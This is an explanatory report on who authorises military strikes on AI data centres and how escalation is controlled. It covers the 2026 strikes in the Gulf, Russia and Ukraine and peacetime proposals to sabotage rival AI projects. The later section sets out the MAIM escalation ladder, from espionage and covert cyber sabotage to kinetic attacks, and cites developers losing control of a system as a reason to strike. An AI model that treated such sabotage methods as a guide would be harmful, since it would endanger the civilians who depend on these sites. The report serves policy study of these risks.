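# Authorisation and escalation controls for military strikes on AI computing infrastructure

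## What AI computing infrastructure is and what must be decided before a strike

Authorisation and escalation controls are the rules and procedures that determine who may order a military attack, what that person must establish beforehand, and how the attacking state tries to keep the fighting from spreading. This report covers attacks on AI computing infrastructure, meaning the data centres that train or run artificial intelligence models and the chips, power supply, cooling and network links they need. An attack can be kinetic, which uses physical force (missiles, bombs, drones or, in the extreme case, nuclear weapons), or it can be a cyberattack, which works through computer systems.

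States at war have begun to attack data centres. Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 and Ukrainian drones hit data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Some strategists propose striking a rival's AI facilities before any war, to keep the rival from gaining a decisive lead. Judging whether a state has properly decided on such a strike requires some knowledge of law and military command, and a few physical facts about data centres. The physical facts determine what a strike can achieve and whom it harms.

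### The parts of a data centre

Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits, defines one as one or more nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that share a hardware owner or an operator and run chips specialised for AI. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Epoch AI's profile of a site in Indiana, lists 18 buildings in operation. A lawyer who has to say whether "the data centre" is a lawful target must therefore first know whether the question concerns one building or all of them.

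The chips that do the calculating in an AI data centre are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom designs such as Google's. Operators pack them into cabinets called racks so that they can exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most new sites need liquid cooling because so much power is concentrated in each rack. A coolant flows through metal plates on the equipment and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors. Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site power plants (usually gas-fired) or both, with diesel generators in reserve.

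### Training and running a model

To train a model, computers work through a vast body of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until they capture the patterns in it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ calculations to train. Running the finished model to answer a user's request, which engineers call inference, takes something like 10¹⁴ calculations per reply. One training run therefore uses about as much computing as a trillion replies, or a thousand replies for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users.

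An attack that stops training delays a future model, while one that stops inference immediately cuts off services in use, some of which matter a good deal to civilians. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting US data centres, counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector, where a model's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or on national security.

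The two activities often share a site. Operators run many jobs in parallel or divide a facility among several users, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out, and outsiders often do not know who is using the machines. Even the computing that a company reserves for research goes mostly to experiments and abandoned models. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. An official's claim that a rival is training its next model at a particular site therefore needs its own evidence of what is running there.

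### Few, large and slow to replace

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest known sites. Power is the capacity available to the computing hardware, in megawatts (MW). Computing capacity is the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would match the site's peak performance.

| Site | Chip owner | Power (MW) | Capacity in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
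| New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are approximate and change quickly. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026 placed Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, and Epoch expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The figures also measure capacity, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of that.

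These five sites hold about 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) that Epoch AI counts across 99 sites, most of them in the United States. Computing is concentrated, but it is less certain how much of the world's AI computing lies outside this count. In September 2026, when the database covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that those sites held 44% of the world's total, which left more than half in places Epoch had not yet catalogued.

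Electricity supply explains much of where AI data centres are located. Epoch AI expected US AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty GW is about 5% of generating capacity in the US and 2.5% in China, but around half in France and 90% in Britain. Only a few countries can host the industry at full scale, although many could host a single large site. Companies build large campuses because a single campus needs one set of permits and because links between distant sites add points of failure to a training run.

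Analysts disagree about whether the concentration will last. Harry Krejsa expects computing to spread from remote mega-centres to smaller sites near users as inference grows, because users want quick answers. He makes this case in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper. Epoch AI thinks distance hardly matters for language models, because a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs some ten seconds to write a thousand words. Epoch's argument is stronger for chatbots, though it accepts that distance matters more for uses such as self-driving vehicles. Training could also spread, since companies can join several sites by fibre-optic cable. So far the big sites keep growing, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

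Land clearing at New Carlisle began in February 2024, and by Epoch AI's estimate seven buildings were running in June 2025. The site reached its present 1,037 MW in October 2026, about 32 months after clearing began, at a capital cost of $39.3 billion. Epoch AI projects 1,925 MW and a capital cost of $72.9 billion by early 2028. Among the large US sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Smaller sites can be built much faster. Ostrovsky mentions a 140 MW site that Elon Musk's company xAI brought into service in 122 days.

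Building time is only a rough guide to replacement time. An owner who still has the land, permits and grid connection can skip those steps, but would have to buy the hardware again in a tight market. Hardware accounts for about $30 billion of the typical $44 billion cost of a gigawatt of server capacity. The American Security Project reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. In May 2026, an estimated 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled, with electricity the main constraint. Export controls make replacement even harder. The Yandex sites housed supercomputers with US-designed Nvidia chips, which Russia has struggled to obtain since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

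Cloud services can resume long before damaged buildings are repaired. Mint reports that after the Gulf strikes most of Amazon's affected customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, but that in September 2026 Amazon still could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities. Training a large model is harder to move than ordinary cloud services because it needs another large cluster.

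### Three purposes

A belligerent may strike a data centre to weaken an enemy it is already fighting. The value of the attack then depends on what the site contributes to the enemy's war effort and how quickly the enemy can move that work elsewhere.

Retaliation in kind answers an attack on one's own computing with an attack on the other side's. It aims to punish the attacker or deter another attack, so the site need not be doing anything of military importance. Reports described the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. Because those strikes also hit an enemy during a war, they show that one strike can serve both as retaliation and for military advantage, and that the reason a government announces may be only part of its reason. Iranian state media, by contrast, said the Gulf strikes were meant to find out whether the sites hosted US military and intelligence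 work, which, taken literally, means Iran attacked before it knew whether they did.

The remaining purpose is to stop an AI project in peacetime, either because a rival state may gain a decisive advantage from it or because its developers have lost control of the system. Such a strike is normally preventive, meaning that it is intended to stop a danger that may arise later, when no enemy attack is imminent. A pre-emptive strike forestalls an attack that the striking state believes is imminent. Advocates of peacetime action often call preventive strikes "pre-emptive", although preventive strikes are harder to justify. According to one strand of this thinking, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

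Prevention also requires the most evidence, because it succeeds only if the project cannot continue elsewhere. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. Customers had by then received the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100 chips, which would put OpenAI's share at about 1.5 to 2.3 million, more than the largest site in the table holds today. Losing one site would have slowed a developer of that size but probably would not have stopped it.

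### Four terms, and one strike decided three ways

Authorisation is a decision that a particular attack may go ahead, made by someone with the legal power to do so. Delegation gives a subordinate that power in advance, usually within limits on the type of target, the area or the expected civilian harm. Legal review is a lawyer's assessment of the proposed attack. In most armed forces the lawyer advises and the commander decides, and a fully authorised strike can still be unlawful. Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or geographical reach, or a shift to a more serious kind of attack, for instance from cyberattacks to missiles. Even a lawful strike can set off a wider war. Staff officers also speak of "escalating" a decision to a superior, but "referral" is a clearer word for that.

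Suppose a country called Corvia has one large data centre. A private company trains its next model there and runs an existing one for banks and clinics. The Corvian army rents part of the site to analyse reconnaissance images. Neighbouring Arden has a plan to hit the site with cruise missiles.

If the two countries are already at war, Arden's lawyers mainly apply the law of armed conflict, which governs how fighting is conducted regardless of who started the war. They must show that the site is a military objective, meaning that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. They base this argument on the army's share of the site. They must also satisfy the rule of proportionality, which prohibits a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.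 A senior commander may be able to approve the strike under delegated authority, unless the government has reserved decisions on such targets for itself.

Suppose Corvia destroyed an Ardenian data centre yesterday, and Arden wants to strike a Corvian one in return. If the two states were already at war, the same tests apply, and the loss of Arden's own site satisfies none of them. If yesterday's attack started the conflict, Arden must also justify using force at all, and self-defence is a much better justification than punishment for an attack that is over. That decision amounts to entering a war, so it would probably go to the head of government and, in some states, to parliament.

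In the last version the countries are at peace, and Arden's intelligence service believes that the company's next model will give Corvia a military lead within a year that Arden could not counter. The main obstacle is the law on the use of force, chiefly the UN Charter, which prohibits force against another state except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. An expected military lead is not an armed attack, so it would not meet the self-defence exception. The law of armed conflict would also apply once the strike began, and Arden would have to comply with both. A commander's wartime delegation would not normally cover the order, and covert sabotage by the intelligence service would need approval through another channel. If the company had lost control of its model, Corvia might switch the site off itself or consent to Arden's help, and consent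 would remove most of the difficulty under the Charter.

### The order of the questions

The purpose comes first because, as Arden's case shows, the answers to the other questions depend on it. Those questions follow in an order that saves work. For example, the question of lawful grounds comes before the choice of target because a state that has no lawful ground for using force cannot gain one by choosing its target carefully.

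1. What is the strike for, and does the evidence about the site support that purpose?
2. Does international law permit force against the other state at all?
3. May the attacker hit this facility, given what it does for the enemy's forces and for civilians?
4. Who has the authority to order the attack by the means proposed, whether conventional, cyber or nuclear, and whose advice or consent does that person need?
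5. How is the other side likely to respond, and who else has a stake? The Gulf sites stood in the UAE and Bahrain and belonged to an American company, so an attack on one building can injure several states.
6. Which limits have the states concerned agreed in advance, or could they still agree before a crisis leaves no time to negotiate?

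## The attacks on data centres in 2026 and who ordered them

The known attacks on data centres in 2026 took place during two wars. Iran began striking commercial data centres in the Gulf in March, during its war with the United States and Israel, and a missile hit a data centre in Tehran the same month. Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September, and Ukraine began hitting Russian ones in October. Governments or armed forces publicly claimed most of these attacks. A public claim shows that a state accepts responsibility for a strike, but not who chose the target, who approved the attack or what that person knew about the building.

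### The first strikes in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones, which are cheap and explode on impact, struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the attack as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres of this kind. Earlier attacks had come through computer networks, as in 2024, when Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a Russian centre with military ties.

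A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, but accounts differ on whether Iran aimed at it. UNIDIR counts all three sites as targets. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech considers Iran's intent unclear. The cautious count is two deliberate strikes and one site that may have been damaged by accident.

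RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two Emirati sites. Iran had been striking Gulf targets fairly precisely, and a Shahed drone can easily hit a building that size. The Georgia Tech researcher points out that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and that those which got through also hit airports and hotels. Data centres are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own, so Iran may have struck them because they were easy targets. The strikes would still have been deliberate, but there would be less reason to think Iran chose the buildings for their military work.

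Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting. Payment, banking and consumer services failed in the UAE and the wider region, and AWS advised customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area.

The attacks' effect on military AI is unknown, according to The Intercept, an American investigative news site. US forces had been using AI, especially Anthropic's model Claude, to analyse intelligence and support operations against Iran. The Georgia Tech researcher explains that the military usually runs Claude on a secure AWS cloud. But the US requires cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the country or on Defense Department bases. Researchers at Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, knew of no special authorisation to move such data to Amazon's Gulf sites. It is therefore well established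 that Amazon served the US military, but not that it used these data centres to do so.

Reports differ on how Iran explained the attacks. According to RUSI, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that launched the drones, told state media that it wanted to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Intercept reports that state television said the purpose was to highlight that role. Only the second version implies that Iran already knew what the sites were used for.

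RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites, and thinks Iran had little reason to be confident that the strikes would weaken either military. It suggests that Iran may also have sought other benefits. Attacks on American technology companies damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest and may hurt the US stock market, while disruption to bank and payment services makes ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Iran could have gained these benefits by striking almost any large, foreign-owned commercial data centre.

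### Target lists and later strikes in the Gulf

On 11 March, Tasnim, a news agency close to the Iranian state, published a list of sites in the region that it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". Goldman's CNN report, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, counts 29 targets, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. The list covered offices as well as data centres. On 31 March, Iranian state media extended the threat to named American companies, including Apple, Meta, Intel, HP, Cisco and Dell. Some of these companies mainly sell hardware, and naming a company does not show what work is done in any particular building.

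More attacks followed within days. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, according to a Financial Times report that the Georgia Tech researcher cites. On 2 April, Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but unlike the Amazon strikes, this one has no other source. reallyducksoup's *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026) reports that an Iranian missile or drone also damaged a site owned by Pure Data Centre Group, a London company, which then paused all its investment in the Middle East. This source is a blog's copy of a news report, so it deserves some caution.

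On 21 July Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain data centre again, this time with a missile. Goldman dates the first attack there to 30 April, four weeks later than the Financial Times report. The two accounts probably describe the same event. Satellite images showed extensive damage. Amazon declined to comment, although its public status page had shown disruption in the region since the spring attack.

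Iran said on Telegram that it had attacked the site again because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Iran's reason would therefore apply to every data centre that those four companies own, but the lawfulness of a strike depends on how the particular site is used. Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, accepts in *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* that the military importance of data centres does not make all of them legitimate targets, but says Iran's strikes were justified because the sites supported American operations.

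By October the fighting had stopped, at least temporarily. *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the war resumed. By then the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus that Iran had explicitly threatened.

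### The strike on Bank Sepah

A missile hit a Tehran data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to a Jerusalem Post report that the Georgia Tech researcher cites. Tasnim published its list the same day, so it is hard to call either the strike or the list a response to the other.

Goldman writes that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's strikes, but does not say which one. It may have been Bank Sepah's, in which case that strike was American and would count as retaliation. Goldman also writes that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by early August, but does not list them. That number is best treated as a minimum, because reports differ on dates and on which damage was deliberate.

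### What Amazon could not restore

Amazon told customers in September that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged sites. Mehr News, retelling an article in TIME, dates the notice to 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, but those who had kept the only copy of their data at the damaged sites lost it permanently. Amazon undertook to replace the damaged equipment, which would restore computing capacity.

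### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russian forces intensified their attacks on Ukraine's data centres and telecommunications in mid-September. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, Russia was looking for other ways to beat Ukraine ("alternative defeat mechanisms") while its army suffered setbacks at the front. *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), by the Ukrainian news outlet NV, reports that assessment and describes the aim as weakening the economy.

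Russia's Defence Ministry gave military reasons for the strikes, and the table lists the use it alleged for each site. Most entries come from *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology news site CNews. The November entry comes from *Russia Hits Oil Refining Facilities Deep Inside Ukraine With Geran Drones* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

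| Date (2026) | Site | Use alleged by Russia's Defence Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processing intelligence for the armed forces |
| September | New-Telco | Exchanging the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's internet traffic |
| September | United DC | International communications for the intelligence services |
| Late September | Vodafone and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | High-speed internet for the armed forces |
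| Early October | Ukrsibbank, Kyiv | Collecting, processing and storing intelligence |
| 22 November (announced) | MKM Telecom | None specific to the site |
| 2 December | A data centre in Dnipro | Communications and internet for processing intelligence and satellite images |

CNews offers no independent confirmation of these uses. Even if the claims are accurate, several describe an ordinary telecommunications business. A company that provides soldiers with high-speed internet usually also provides it to households, so the alleged use is weak evidence of how much of the site's work was military. The ministry also called its strikes "a forced digital detox", according to the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (*Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*, 2026). The joke relies on ordinary people losing their connections, which suggests that the ministry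 welcomed civilian outages. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia was trying to destabilise life in Ukraine and terrorise civilians because it was failing on the battlefield.

Ukrainian officials said that the late-September attacks disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households. The attacks also disrupted television broadcasts, and some internet and hosting companies had trouble serving customers after Russian forces hit the Parkovy telecommunications centre and an office of Kyivstar, a mobile operator. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports, citing Kyiv's mayor, that an attack on the city's Solomianskyi district on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child. Those figures are for the whole district, so some of the casualties may be unrelated to strikes on data centres.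 Meduza counted at least eight companies whose data centres Russian forces had damaged or destroyed between late September and 8 October.

One of the destroyed sites belonged to MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, drove to the building on 23 September and found a column of black smoke and a block cordoned off by police. His staff had been sheltering elsewhere. Only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker presents this as an example of good preparation in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation. It also means that an attacker may achieve very little by destroying a building, at least where the work is web hosting.

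### Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centres

Ukraine's best-documented strikes hit three sites of Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine and is heavily involved in the country's AI development. On 8 October drones started a fire at the Yandex data centre in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region southeast of Moscow. Nobody was hurt, but the whole site shut down. Yandex Cloud at first described an "incident" with the power supply and advised customers to move some services elsewhere. That evening the company still did not know whether it could restore the equipment.

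Drones disabled part of Yandex's large Kaluga site the next day and shut down its Vladimir site completely on 11 October, again without injuries. An Associated Press report on Boston 25 News relies on Yandex's own statements for the damage. This part of the record is firmer than most because the company had little reason to exaggerate its losses.

The Sasovo strike disrupted Russian Railways, T-Bank, the mobile operator MegaFon and the classified-advertising site Avito, among others. The independent Russian outlet Astra reported that after the Vladimir strike, people in dozens of Russian cities could not order taxis or use banking services. Users in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia, which had not attacked Ukraine's data centres, had the same problems.

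These attacks probably did more harm to AI work than any others in 2026. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and the Council on Foreign Relations places all three at the sites that Ukraine struck. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace. A fire and a shutdown do not prove that the computing hardware burned, and nobody outside Yandex can say how many of the chips survived. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in mid-October that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, although he assumed it was significant because two of the data centres were still offline. His remarks appear in *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), an article on the Armenian website mitk.am.

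On 14 October, Ukrainian drones attacked a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) suggests a serious setback, but a senior Sberbank executive said that operations were unaffected. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, so an attack could delay future computing without interrupting current services.

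By 23 October drones had also hit a server farm belonging to VKontakte, a Russian social network. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports persistent failures in payments, navigation and cloud services, and cites expert estimates that repairs could take months or years. In November The Moscow Times judged in *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) that the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank had added to the difficulties of an industry already short of chips and electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to make almost no difference to the global AI race, and cites an estimate that Russian AI is as much as three to five years behind that of the United States and China.

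President Volodymyr Zelensky explained the campaign to journalists on the day of the Sasovo strike, saying "We always respond in kind" and that Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centres and was still doing so. Asked about Yandex in particular, he said "We responded to them" and declined to give all the details. Hyatt (2026) reports these remarks in *'We always respond in kind'*, published by the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian newspaper. An unnamed senior official familiar with the operation gave mitk.am a similar reason, saying that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians it could do the same.

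Other accounts give different aims. The mitk.am article mentions disrupting military planning and communications, while CNA and Euronews present the strikes as blows to Russia's AI industry. Ukraine may well have had all these aims, but retaliation is the only one that these accounts attribute to President Zelensky. He also suggested that the Yandex strikes had reduced the activity of automated accounts on social media, but others soon disputed this.

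Russian companies reacted by looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Russia's attacks continued. On 22 November its Defence Ministry announced that Geran drones, the Russian version of the Shahed, had hit MKM Telecom's server rooms, and overnight into 2 December drones struck the data centre in Dnipro. CNews had no information on the damage there.

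### Who gave the orders

None of these accounts names the person who approved a particular strike, but they contain some evidence of how senior the decision-makers were. That evidence differs by attacker.

Public evidence traces Iran's first strikes to the IRGC but no further. RUSI leaves open whether Iran's remaining leaders decided to strike or a more junior commander acted on his own under a decentralised system, and regards the difference as largely irrelevant to the strategic consequences. The difference is central to authorisation, because a commander who picks a convenient target under broad instructions makes a different kind of decision from a government that resolves to attack American computing. Tasnim's list cannot settle who made the decision, because it appeared ten days after the strikes and may describe a policy that did not yet exist on 1 March.

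The July attack on Bahrain looks more like a decision by senior leaders. By then Iran had published a list that included Amazon's sites, threatened American companies through state media and already struck in Bahrain. It also claimed the July attack and gave a reason for it. It is reasonable to infer that a senior authority had approved attacks on such targets in general, but it is still unknown whether anyone senior approved the missile launch of 21 July. Outsiders would have to establish that the attack on the Oracle site in Dubai took place as Iran described it before they could determine who ordered it.

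It is unclear from the reports whether the missile used in the Bank Sepah strike was American or Israeli. Until that is known, nobody outside the two governments can say which chain of command to examine.

Russia's Defence Ministry repeatedly claimed its strikes and gave similar military reasons for them. It identified the unit behind the November attack as the Varyag brigade of drone operators. Such a long series of strikes on one type of target, most of them explained by the ministry, suggests a centrally directed campaign, and the Institute for the Study of War likewise attributes the change of approach to the Kremlin. Both conclusions are inferences from the pattern of strikes. The ministry did not name whoever selected the data centres, and no public evidence shows that President Vladimir Putin approved individual targets.

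The most senior official whom the evidence connects to any of these attacks is Zelensky, Ukraine's president and commander-in-chief. Within hours of the Sasovo strike, he acknowledged it as Ukraine's response and defended a general policy of answering in kind. He very likely approved that policy beforehand, but his remarks do not show that he chose Yandex as a target or saw an assessment of what the Sasovo site did for the Russian military. He spoke before the strikes on Kaluga, Vladimir and Saratov. He may have approved each of them separately, or his commanders may have treated the policy he had already announced as sufficient authority.

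## Proposals to strike a rival's AI projects before a war begins

Proposals to attack AI infrastructure in peacetime predate the wartime attacks of 2026, and their best-known proponents have different aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants every country to stop developing advanced AI and would use force against one that refused. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a balance of power in which states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Jacob Stokes wants the United States to work out in advance how it might stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across a wide range of tasks. The strikes they discuss would be preventive, because the danger they have in mind is not imminent.

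### An airstrike to enforce a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In March 2023 TIME published his article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Researchers and technology executives had just published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In his view, if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans under present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

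He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They would lower the cap as training methods improved. International agreements would keep the banned work from moving abroad.

The airstrike comes at the end of this list, as a means of enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, the other states should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He was asking states to accept the risk that a conventional strike might lead to nuclear war, which is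 extreme but is not the call for nuclear attack that some readers took it to be.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that one more large cluster would probably kill everyone. If that is true, even a considerable risk of nuclear war is the smaller danger. A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred, or who expects warning signs before a catastrophe, has much less reason to accept that risk. Yudkowsky considers an American cluster as dangerous as a Chinese one, so a government that kept training large models itself could not cite him to justify bombing a rival's clusters. MIRI has since drafted a treaty that sets out such a ban in more detail.

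### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, was written by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, states will deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They compare it to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither dared to attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and so has little reason to try.

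Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have a motive to interfere with a rival's AI project before they know how it will turn out. If the developers keep control of the system, their government may gain an advantage that leaves other states defenceless. If they lose control, the system may endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also consider large AI projects relatively easy to sabotage. They conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not any government has adopted it as policy.

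They expect a state that wants to stop a rival to begin with the mildest measures, and they describe an escalation ladder, a ranked list of hostile acts from least to most severe:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
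3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker disrupts a data centre or its power supply in a way that the victim is bound to notice.
4. Kinetic attack on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this will probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Espionage does not damage equipment, but every later step depends on it, because a state cannot tell when to act without knowing what its rival is doing.

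Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the arrangement will stay stable only if each side's readiness to sabotage is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it and each knows that the other knows. Suppose Arden, the imaginary state from the opening section, uses a cyberattack to disable the cooling system at Corvia's data centre. If Corvia has long understood that Arden would respond this way to a bid for AI dominance, it can recognise the attack as a limited act with a limited aim. Otherwise, Corvia may think a general war has begun.

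*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists further conditions. The powers should communicate their escalation ladders clearly, place AI infrastructure far from population centres and let one another see something of their data centres. Remote sites would reduce deaths from an explosion or fire, but would do less to protect people who depend on the site's services, such as the users in Kazakhstan and Armenia who were affected when Ukraine struck Yandex. Openness would let a government show that it was using a large site for ordinary services and not to seek dominance.

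Some steps of the ladder, such as a public warning or an overt cyberattack, are compatible with the condition of common knowledge, but covert sabotage relies on concealment. If Corvia mistakes the damage for an engineering fault, it learns nothing about Arden's resolve and starts again. If it suspects sabotage but cannot prove who was responsible, it may blame the wrong country. Covert sabotage can therefore delay a project without deterring anyone.

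TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in favour of MAIM, combines sabotage with measures to keep dangerous AI from spreading and with more chip production in the United States, which depends heavily on Taiwan for chips. Increasing domestic production conflicts to some extent with deterrence, because a country that can make its own chips can replace destroyed ones sooner and so has less to fear from sabotage.

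### The CNAS report

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, is deputy head of Indo-Pacific research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS published his *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Most of it concerns how AGI might change the competition between the United States and China, though much of the press presented it as a plan to bomb Chinese data centres.

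Stokes asks what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting when or whether it will arrive. AGI could affect the balance of power through economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a loss of control over the system, or political upheaval. He expects none of these effects to be automatic. A state would have to put AGI to valuable uses at an acceptable cost, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

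These findings weaken the case for a preventive strike. A government that bombs a rival's data centres to avoid being dominated must believe that the rival is trying to build AGI, that it will succeed, and that success will bring dominance. CNAS treats the first and third as open questions.

Stokes divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. He accepts that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI emerges. His recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI, setting up diplomatic channels with China and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The recommendation closest to a strike reads, in part, "Conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene", and the executive summary does not mention missiles or bombs.

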